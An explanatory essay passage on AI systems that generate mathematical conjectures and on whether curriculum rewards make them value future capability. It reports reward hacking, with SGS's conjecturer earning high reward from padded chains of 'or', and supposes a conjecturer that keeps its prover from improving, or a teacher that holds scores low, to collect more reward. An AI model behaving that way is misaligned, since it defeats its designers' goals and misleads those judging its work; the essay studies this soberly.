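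When the system started with zero, the next-number function and equality, the best evolved programs found about 10 entries per exploration. This compares with 4.7 for random choices and 8.2 for the best hand-written measure, which favours concepts that take few steps to build. When the system started with basic arithmetic, the best evolved programs found 22 to 24 entries, compared with 8.6 for the same hand-written measure. The system rediscovered powers and prime numbers.

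The system had more trouble with conjectures and found few of those on the list. Some programs also rated equality too highly, which led to many redundant or empty statements. By the time the system reached prime numbers, it had accumulated so many other concepts that it could hardly use the primes.

The system learned its measure of interestingness, but people chose the list of targets that the measure should lead to. They also wrote the rules for building concepts and the basic features that the scoring programs could use. For number theory, the list had 180 entries from a textbook, and the best result covered only about 13% of them. A field that nobody has explored would have no such list to learn from.

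### A library that grows

Kasaura, Onda and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean*, let a system add its own theorems to a library. Their Conjecturing-Proving Loop uses OpenAI's o3 model for both roles and never changes the model's weights. In each round:

1. The model reads the library and writes new conjectures in Lean.
2. Lean removes any that it can derive directly from an existing theorem.
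3. The model makes up to 16 attempts at each remaining conjecture and sees Lean's error message after each failure.
4. The proved conjectures and their proofs join the library, which the model reads in the next round.

The library began with three definitions from topology, without their usual names so that the model couldn't rely on what it had read about them. One defines an α-open set as a set that lies inside

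the interior of the closure of its interior

The interior of a set excludes its edge points, and the closure includes them all. For example, the open interval from −1 to 1 with the points 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on removed is α-open. Its interior also excludes 0, because some removed points are arbitrarily close to 0, but the closure of that interior includes 0 and all the removed points.

Kasaura and colleagues tested whether the loop would find a theorem from a 1965 research paper, which states that the intersection of any two α-open sets is also α-open. The loop found it in 5 of 20 runs. A simpler system that wrote each statement together with its proof found it in none of 20 runs, though it produced an average of 328 theorems per run, compared with the loop's 106.

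Attempting each statement several times raises the share of hard theorems among those the model proves. Suppose the model is equally likely to write an easy statement, which it proves in half its attempts, and a hard one, which it proves in 2%. With one attempt at each, it will prove 25 easy theorems for every hard one. With 16 attempts at each, the ratio falls to less than 4 to 1.

The growing library of generated theorems also helped the model prove the target theorem again. The model succeeded in 7 of 80 attempts with the library and in none of 80 without it. The proof that Kasaura and colleagues published doesn't use any of the generated theorems as a lemma, so the model seems to have learned a method of proof from them.

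The loop had no reward for interesting theorems. People chose definitions they knew to be fruitful and had to recognize the important theorem among the others in the library. Kasaura and colleagues say that this theorem was relatively natural to conjecture. One of the first questions a topologist would ask about a kind of set is whether the intersection of two such sets is also of that kind.

### Finding a concept in data

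Aggarwal and colleagues tried to get a system to rediscover a concept that took mathematicians more than a century to work out. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In 1758, Euler conjectured that corners minus edges plus faces, or *V* − *E* + *F*, equals 2 for every polyhedron. But shapes with a hole, such as a picture frame, give 0. Mathematicians eventually explained the exceptions with Betti numbers, which describe features such as holes. The first Betti number, *b*<sub>1</sub>, is 0 for a sphere and 2 for a doughnut-shaped surface.

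The system has two agents with opposing goals. One steers a search for formulas that fit a collection of surfaces. It gets its largest reward when a prover proves its statement, and a small one for writing longer statements. The other agent decides which surfaces the first one sees and is penalized when a proof succeeds. This can lead the first agent to move beyond easy patterns that hold for only some of the surfaces.

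On a collection of spheres and doughnut shapes, 5.7% of the full system's statements used *b*<sub>1</sub>, compared with 3.2% without the reward for provability. The formula search on its own produced 750 statements and never found *b*<sub>1</sub>, so the learning mattered.

The best statements were still weaker than Euler's formula. One amounted to "if *b*<sub>1</sub> = 0, then *V* − *E* + *F* is not 0". On these surfaces *V* − *E* + *F* is always 2 or 0, so "not 0" and "equal to 2" are true of the same surfaces, and the reward doesn't favour the more precise claim. Another statement included *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, but it assumed that *b*<sub>1</sub> was both 0 and 2, a contradiction from which anything follows.

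People had also done much of the work in advance. They supplied the surfaces as matrices, and the variables were standard properties of those matrices. Reaching the concept took only one subtraction, because *b*<sub>1</sub> is one of these properties minus another. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that describing surfaces through this kind of algebra was itself a breakthrough, and that their experiments can't entirely control for it.

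### Using how theorems build on one another

*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar, 2026) describes an agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, that starts from a published paper. The agent reads the paper, then looks for related theorems in its references and in later papers that cite it. It draws a graph in which each link records how one theorem changes another, for example by weakening an assumption or widening the setting. The links don't show which theorems a proof uses. The agent then looks for a natural next step and proposes it as a conjecture.

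One of the starting papers was about Wythoff Nim. In this game, two players take turns removing tokens from two piles, either any number from one pile or the same number from both. Whoever takes the last token wins. A player who must move from piles of 1 and 2, 3 and 5, or 4 and 7 will lose against perfect play. The paper proves that if we relabel finitely many positions as wins or losses, the losing positions far from the start still follow the original pattern, up to a shift by whole numbers.

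An agent that was not told to draw a graph proposed a refinement for relabelling a rectangle of positions in the same game. The agent with the graph found an older theorem, two citations away, about a family of related games in which the shifts are fractions. It then proposed a single statement to cover every finite relabelling of every game in the family, the sort of unification mathematicians value if it is true.

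Three language models compared the two agents' conjectures for each of 30 papers. They chose the graph's conjecture in 50 of 90 comparisons and the other agent's in 29, with 11 ties. They rated the graph's conjectures as more significant and ambitious, but less plausible. A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers preferred the graph's conjecture for 8 of them. These results are encouraging but weak, because the models' overall preference could easily be due to chance if each paper counts only once (*p* = 0.13). Nobody has proved any of the conjectures.

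This system relies more on human judgement than the other three, because researchers thought the theorems in its graph were worth publishing. It is also instructed to pose a conjecture that an expert would consider worth working on. Kambhamettu and colleagues note that the method tends to produce extensions of known theorems and may miss unexpected connections between distant fields.

### What a difficulty reward leaves out

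A difficulty reward applies to statements, so it doesn't reward a system for inventing definitions. Definitions are also hard to judge in advance. When Gangloff repeated the mathlib study with 43,306 definitions, the features known in advance predicted which ones contributors list as main definitions with an AUROC of only 0.609. Later use was a better predictor, at 0.677. Once current use was known, the features did not improve predictions of future use. Gangloff suggests that a system could keep a new definition provisionally and see what it makes possible.

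Difficulty rewards also don't measure how useful a theorem is in later proofs. STP and SGS add proved conjectures to the training data, but not to the library as lemmas that later proofs can cite. A conjecture that could shorten a hundred other proofs therefore gets no more reward than an equally hard one that could shorten none. Changing this would require both adding proved conjectures to the library and accounting for their use in the reward.

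Some problems are valuable mainly because of the work they inspire before anyone solves them. In 1900, David Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. Aggarwal and colleagues describe how the goal changed from finding such a method to proving that none exists, which led to new work in number theory and logic. The proof was not completed until 1970, so a difficulty reward would have been zero for 70 years. A reward for measured improvement could in principle credit such work, but SOAR measures improvement over only ten training updates.

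## Whether a curriculum reward makes a system value future capability

Conjecturers write exercises that help provers with harder problems, but training alone could produce the same exercises. The exercises therefore don't show that a conjecturer has the later improvement in mind, even though a person who picks a warm-up exercise usually expects it to help with a harder problem.

### Research as planning over outcomes

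Some writers on AI risk care about this question because they think an AI can't do real research without pursuing goals. Barnett and Gillen (2024) argue in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training* that success in novel science depends on reaching an outcome despite new and varied obstacles, so an AI able to do such work will be "well described as taking actions in order to achieve goals". They expect that current methods would give such an AI unintended and catastrophic goals.

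A system is well described as having a goal if it keeps reaching the same outcome when the obstacles change, whatever goes on inside it. For example, a chess program that wins against every defence has the goal of checkmate in this sense.

In September 2021, AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether mathematics could be an exception. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Gillen wrote their report. He described hard problems as searches for an input that leads to a high-scoring result. Choosing a practice problem fits this description well. The input is the problem, the result is the prover after training on it, and the score is the number of target problems the prover can then solve.

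Ngo described a theorem prover, much like Minimo or STP, that learns from a contest between a problem setter and a solver. His intuition was that it could become far better than people at proving theorems without having goals about the world. Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what theorem proving requires will underestimate how much it shares with other kinds of thinking. He compared it to training a system to drive red cars well, which can't be done without also making it good at driving blue ones.

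But he partly agreed with Ngo. A "shallow mind" might be able to prove a single theorem only slightly beyond human reach, using a huge stock of proof patterns learned through self-play. He wasn't sure this would work, and he didn't think such a system would be much help with research on AI safety.

AI systems have since settled some open problems in mathematics, but most of those results came from general-purpose models working as agents, so they don't show how far a shallow self-play prover could get. STP and SGS are much closer to what Yudkowsky described, and neither has proved anything that mathematicians couldn't.

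AI systems may also acquire goals for commercial reasons. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because users want it and investors are excited about it. That may well be true of their products, but it doesn't show whether a conjecturer has goals.

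### Choosing what to learn from

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern gives a different reason to expect agency in systems that learn. A tool AI answers questions and leaves people to act, while an agent AI acts by itself. Gwern argues that agents will also be better learners, because a system that can choose actions can choose its own training data.

A learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, to within 0.001, and each example is a number labelled as above or below the cut-off. With random examples, it needs roughly 1,000 before one is likely to fall close enough. If it can choose, it asks about the midpoint, discards the half that can't contain the cut-off, and repeats. Ten questions are enough, because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. In general, the number of examples falls from about 1/*ε* to about log(1/*ε*),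 where *ε* is the permitted error.

A conjecturer does something similar for a prover when it avoids problems that the prover always or never solves. But the halving rule is one line of arithmetic, and hardly anyone would say that it values knowledge. Gwern's argument is a good reason to build systems that choose their data, but it doesn't show that such a system represents the purpose of its choices. The essay also uses "action" very broadly, to include setting a learning rate and deciding which part of an image to process for longer.

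It is also unclear how much of a model's ability comes from choosing data. Today's language models gain most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text. For instance, most of STP's score on miniF2F came from its starting model rather than self-play.

### Aim, reward and representation

Asking whether a system values capability conflates three questions: what the designers want, what training rewards, and what the conjecturer represents when it writes a statement.

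Bailey and colleagues want SGS to solve every problem on a list of target problems if it runs for long enough. The conjecturer's reward combines the difficulty of a conjecture with the Guide's rating of it, and neither part measures whether the prover got better at those problems. In the version without the Guide, the conjecturer earned high rewards for long chains of "or" that did little to help solve them.

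The reward used in training can also differ from any objective the model represents. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) makes this distinction. It counts a trained model as an optimizer only if the model searches internally among possible outputs or plans for ones that do well by an objective it represents. Even then, that objective may differ from the one used in training. The usual comparison is with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but gave them desires for food, sex and company. People can satisfy the desire for sex while using birth control to avoid having children.

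Alex Turner went further in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. He argued that we shouldn't assume that a system trained with rewards will try to get reward. A reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, and this need not include any thought of the reward. The training rule in SGS shows what he means. For a conjecture *c* written in response to a prompt *x*, the system changes the conjecturer's weights in the direction

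*r* · ∇ log *π*(*c* | *x*)

Here *π*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes *c*, and ∇ stands for the change in weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The reward *r* is rescaled so that the lowest in the batch becomes 0 and the highest 1. If the rewards in a batch run from 0 to 6, a conjecture that earned 3 has *r* = 0.5, so its change in weights is multiplied by one half. The reward affects only the size of the change and never appears in the conjecturer's prompt, so the model can learn to write well-rewarded statements without any notion of a reward.

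A common reply is that the model may come to pursue reward anyway. If training covers many different situations, a model that works out what will score well and writes that will get more reward than one with a fixed set of habits, so training would reinforce this strategy. This seems a serious possibility for a large general-purpose model trained on text about reinforcement learning, but a remote one for Minimo's small network, which was not pretrained on any text.

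The SGS results fit a habit somewhat better than reward-seeking. The chains of "or" became common only halfway through the run, whereas a model that knew the reward formula could have exploited it from the first round. But nobody had told the model the formula, so a reward-seeking model might have needed that long to discover how to exploit it.

### Where the looking ahead happens

Minimo's tree search is the clearest case of looking ahead in any of these systems. But it looks only as far as the end of the current proof and doesn't account for what the prover will be able to do after more training.

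Less is known about what happens while a conjecturer writes a statement. The model produces one token at a time, but it must prepare for later tokens to some extent. For instance, an assumption that *a* ≤ *b* ≤ *c* is useful only if the rest of the statement uses it. The model could also be anticipating the proof, or even the difficulties of a particular prover, but the finished statement doesn't show whether it is.

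The instructions in SGS ask the conjecturer for a lemma or related theorem that is "useful for proving the above statement" and simpler to prove. They don't mention training, a prover or later rounds. A conjecturer that followed them exactly would have to think about how a proof of the target might go, but not about how to teach a prover. Yet the system uses the lemma only as practice, and the prover can't cite it when attempting the target. The instructions allow other text before the final statement, and if a conjecturer used that space to reason, it would be an obvious place to look for any mention of the prover's abilities.

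SOAR's teacher gets even less information. It receives the same prompt at every step, without the hard problems or any report on the student. Anything it has learned about the student is stored in its weights, through training on past rewards. Yet its problems did change as the student improved. Sundaram and colleagues show a run in which the problems went from word problems and basic formulas to short, equation-heavy problems in algebra and calculus between one stage of promotion and the next. Since the prompt stayed the same, changes to the weights must have produced the shift.

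In both systems, most of the adaptation comes from the training loop. When Bailey and colleagues froze the conjecturer, its problems soon became too easy for the prover.

If "the system" means the whole loop, it has a modest goal in the behavioural sense. If the prover becomes stronger, the practice problems also become harder after some rounds, much as a thermostat adjusts the heating to hold a room at a set temperature. But the network that writes the statements need not have that goal, just as the boiler doesn't have the goal of keeping the room at that temperature.

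### Three practice problems

The reward's horizon also matters. Suppose a conjecturer can propose one of three problems, and the prover attempts the proposed problem eight times.

- **Problem A** is a padded statement. It is hard, but practice on it teaches the prover nothing.
- **Problem B** is easier. Once the prover has trained on it, three target problems come within reach.
- **Problem C** requires a new technique that doesn't help with any target yet. Combined with what the prover learns over the next two rounds, it brings eight targets within reach.

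| Problem | Correct proofs in 8 attempts | Difficulty reward | Targets gained at once | Targets gained two rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0.625 | 0 | 8 |

The difficulty column uses SGS's formula without the Guide or the cut-off for easy conjectures. A is the best choice by that measure. The Guide would probably give A a lower score because of its padding, but it has no information about how much B or C would help this particular prover.

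SOAR's reward is highest for B. If we treat each problem as a whole practice set and test on 64 hard problems, B earns 3/64, or about 0.047, while A and C earn 0.

To favour C, a reward has to add up the improvements over several rounds. If Acc<sub>0</sub> is the prover's accuracy on the targets at the start and Acc<sub>3</sub> its accuracy after three rounds, the sum is

(Acc<sub>1</sub> − Acc<sub>0</sub>) + (Acc<sub>2</sub> − Acc<sub>1</sub>) + (Acc<sub>3</sub> − Acc<sub>2</sub>) = Acc<sub>3</sub> − Acc<sub>0</sub>

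The intermediate terms cancel, so the conjecturer's total reward is how much the prover improves from start to end. This comes closer than any other formula to rewarding future capability.

Even then, the choice depends on how much later rewards count. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a factor *γ* below 1 for every round of delay. B is then worth 3 and C is worth 8*γ*<sup>2</sup>, so C is worth more only if *γ* is above √(3/8), or about 0.61. With *γ* = 0.5, for example, C is worth 2.

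SOAR could not simply switch to such a sum. Unless a step ends in a promotion, SOAR returns the student to its earlier weights, which would erase whatever the student had learned from C. If C were in a set promoted because of better problems in it, SOAR would credit the gain two rounds later to the set it was testing then. Following every set for three rounds would take at least 48 student trainings per step instead of 16, and far more if the system also compared different ways to continue. There would also be more ways for luck to affect the result.

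Even a conjecturer that learned to choose C might not represent the later rounds. A program can learn from experience that some kinds of action tend to earn more points in the long run, and then give up points now without working out how those actions will lead to the gain. Many chess players bring out their knights early because it tends to go well, with no particular sequence of moves in mind. Similarly, a conjecturer could learn that problems with unfamiliar techniques tend to lead to more points later.

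### A goal or a habit

The best argument that a conjecturer values capability starts with how well its choices track what the prover needs. In SGS, the Guide's scores stayed level during training while the difficulty part of the reward rose, even as the prover improved. The conjecturer got better at matching its problems to the prover's changing ability. SOAR's teacher learned to write problems that helped students with hard problems the teacher had never seen. We usually judge what people value by what they reliably choose. By that standard, SOAR's teacher values its student's improvement to some degree, and it seems unfair to also demand proof of an inner representation.

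The best argument against the claim that a curriculum reward makes a system value future capability is that a learned habit would produce the same choices. Between updates, a conjecturer is a fixed rule that turns a prompt into probabilities for the next token. If someone replaced the prover with a much weaker one, the next batch of conjectures would be no different. The conjectures match the prover's ability only because an outside procedure keeps adjusting the conjecturer. Evolution can similarly fit a flower's shape to the tongue of the moth that pollinates it without the flower having any goal.

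A teacher whose response is fixed could still have a model of the learner, however. A textbook writer can't watch readers but may have a typical one in mind. Because SOAR's prompt is constant, the teacher can respond to this student's current state only through training, but its weights could still represent what students like this one tend to lack.

For the current systems, though, habit is the more likely explanation, because it is simpler and accounts for all of these results. SOAR's untrained teacher could already write useful problems some of the time, and the reward seems mainly to have made them more common, which doesn't require a new goal.

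### Whether a better prover is good for the conjecturer

A conjecturer could value the prover's capability as a means to something else or for its own sake, just as a person may learn French to get a job or because they enjoy speaking it.

The conjecturer could value capability as a means to its own reward only if a better prover led to more reward, but under a difficulty reward a better prover leads to less. If the conjecturer proposes A ten rounds in a row, the prover learns nothing from it, so A earns 0.875 each time, for a total of 8.75. If it proposes B ten times and the prover masters B after one round, the total is 0.5. A conjecturer that planned ahead to collect as much difficulty reward as possible would therefore try to keep the prover from improving, by looking for problems that stay hard however long the prover practises, even though the designers chose the reward to promote capability.

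Current systems don't encourage such planning because each update to the conjecturer uses the reward from a single round. This short horizon makes C worthless to the conjecturer and also removes any benefit from holding the prover back.

Rewards for measured improvement can have the same flaw. In SOAR, the student returns to its old weights as long as the average reward stays at or below 0.01, so the same problems can earn the same reward again. A teacher that kept the average at 0.009 for 200 steps would collect 1.8 in total. If the student kept every improvement, the total could never exceed 1, the reward for going from solving none of the hard problems to solving all of them. SOAR's training doesn't reward the teacher for keeping the average low, since it only compares problem sets within a single step. But if designers wanted a longer horizon, they would have to make sure that students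 kept what they learned.

A conjecturer might instead value capability as a means to solving the targets. That would be closest to what the designers of SGS want, and more practice would be pointless once the prover had solved every target. We can't tell from SGS's behaviour whether its conjecturer has this preference, because the software itself stops prompting it for conjectures about solved targets.

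A system that valued capability for its own sake would keep choosing to practice even when the improvement served no further purpose. Minimo, which has no targets, keeps looking for harder problems because its software prompts it for a hard conjecture every time, so its persistence doesn't show that it values capability.

### What language models do when they teach

Testing whether a language model can take a learner's knowledge into account is easier when the model has some evidence about the learner. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a teaching task that the researchers had previously used with people.

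The task uses a network of numbered nodes, each worth some points. A learner moves from the top to the bottom and adds up the points along its route. It knows only some of the connections and takes the best route it knows. The teacher has a full map and the learner's route, and may reveal one connection.

In the example from the instructions, the learner goes from 0 to 1 to 5 to 8 and earns 4. Point 5 also connects to point 7, which is worth 3, while point 8 is worth 1. A learner who knew about that connection would have taken it, so this learner evidently doesn't know it. Revealing the connection raises the score to 6.

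An ideal teacher would consider every set of connections *T* that the learner might know. It would value a connection *x* at

*U*(*x*) = Σ *P*(*T* | route) · (*V*(*T* + *x*) − *V*(*T*))

where *P*(*T* | route) is the probability of *T* given the route, and *V* is the score of the best route that the learner can find. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities, and revealing *x* would add 2 in one case and nothing in the other. Then *U*(*x*) is 1. The difference in brackets has the same form as SOAR's reward, performance after teaching minus performance before. SOAR measures the difference by training students, while the ideal teacher works out what to expect in advance.

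Harootonian and colleagues fitted this formula and several simpler rules to each model's choices. One simpler rule is to reveal the connection whose two ends are worth the most, regardless of the learner. The ideal teacher's formula best fit most models' choices, and most models also scored close to the ideal. Human teachers were more divided, with some reasoning about the learner and others relying on shortcuts.

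Most of these models chose as if they had worked out what the learner didn't know, but the simple rule often gives the same answer. In the example above, the connection from 5 to 7 has ends worth 1 and 3, the highest total on the map, so a teacher who never thought about the learner would reveal it too. Harootonian and colleagues warn that a model could have learned a sophisticated mapping from routes to good advice without representing anyone's knowledge. To find out whether a model does represent it, they suggest using maps designed to defeat shortcuts and learners who behave in ways the models are unlikely to have encountered.

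The second experiment gives a reason to be cautious in interpreting the good fit. Before each lesson in a training phase, some models had to mark three connections that the learner probably didn't know. Their choices were sensible, but the exercise, which improves later teaching in people, didn't reliably help the models, and some taught worse. They may already have been making the inference and gained nothing from writing it down, or they may be able to infer what a learner lacks without using the answer to choose a lesson.

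The study provides evidence about the models' ability but not their values, because its instructions told them to help the student. It also gave them the learner's route, while the conjecturers in SGS and SOAR get no such evidence about the prover. A conjecturer built on a strong general-purpose model might well adapt its problems to a particular prover if its prompt included the prover's recent failures. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B is a less promising candidate because it follows most instructions poorly.

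### Tests that could tell a goal from a habit

The following experiments would test how a conjecturer behaves when a habit and a goal lead to different choices. They don't require a settled definition of valuing.

Researchers could train two versions of a prover, one weak at induction and one weak at inequalities, then prompt the same frozen conjecturer with a sample of each prover's failed and successful attempts. If the conjecturer used this evidence, it would write more induction problems for the first prover and more inequalities for the second, whereas a conjecturer with fixed habits would write much the same problems for both.

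Topics alone would be weak evidence, since a model might copy the subject of the failed attempts. It would be better to train each prover on each set of problems separately and see whether it improves more with the set written for it. The weaknesses should also be ones that never came up while the conjecturer was training. Today's conjecturers would fail this test trivially because their prompts have no place for a prover's failed attempts, so researchers would first have to train one on a range of provers.

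One test would be to tell the conjecturer that training has ended, so practice can no longer change the prover's weights. A conjecturer that wrote practice problems to improve the prover would then have no reason to continue, while one that wrote them out of habit would keep going. SGS's current instructions wouldn't work for this test, because a lemma that helps prove the target is useful even if nobody trains on it. The conjecturer would need a choice between a good practice problem and something useful right away, such as a lemma the prover could cite.

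A model might fail to react because it didn't understand or didn't believe the announcement. Researchers could check its understanding by asking it what follows from the announcement. They should also try replacing the announcement with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, in case any change to the prompt affects the output.

**Offer reward now against improvement later.** Here the conjecturer chooses between a problem like A, which earns more at once, and one like B, which improves the prover. What the improvement leads to can then vary, and different motives predict different choices:

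| What a better prover leads to | Habit of writing what scored well | Pursuit of reward | Capability as a means to solving targets | Capability for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| much more reward later | A | B | B | B |
| more solved targets, but no extra reward | A | A | B | B |
| nothing further | A | A | A | B |

Only the last row would distinguish valuing capability for itself from valuing it as a means. But a language model that chose B there might only be repeating what people write about the benefits of learning. Minimo would avoid this problem because it was not trained on human text, but it also can't read a description of the choice. It would have to learn the effects of each kind of problem through training, and long training could create the habit that the experiment is supposed to rule out.

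Researchers could also train a simple classifier to predict, from the conjecturer's internal activity as it writes a problem, how much that problem will improve the prover. The classifier would have to tell B from A, since otherwise it might only be detecting difficulty. If altering the activity it relies on also changed which problems the conjecturer wrote, that would be fairly direct evidence that the conjecturer uses an estimate of improvement. It would not show whether the estimate serves some further goal.

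None of these tests involves a plan with several steps, which is the main concern of the argument about research and goals. Barkeshli and colleagues include such planning among their criteria for an AI that discovers mathematics by itself. Such an agent should select its most interesting results, give reasons for the selection, and be able to produce a research programme as well as proofs. The reasons can be non-verbal, such as an estimate of how much a theorem would shorten other proofs.

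Researchers could also test for a goal more easily in a system that proposes a research programme than in one that proposes a single conjecture. They could ask a conjecturer for a sequence of problems that leads to a particular target, then make one of the problems unusable, for example by showing that it is false. A system that was only producing plausible sequences might continue with the next problem, while one that was aiming at the target would look for another way to teach the missing step, and keep looking if that failed.
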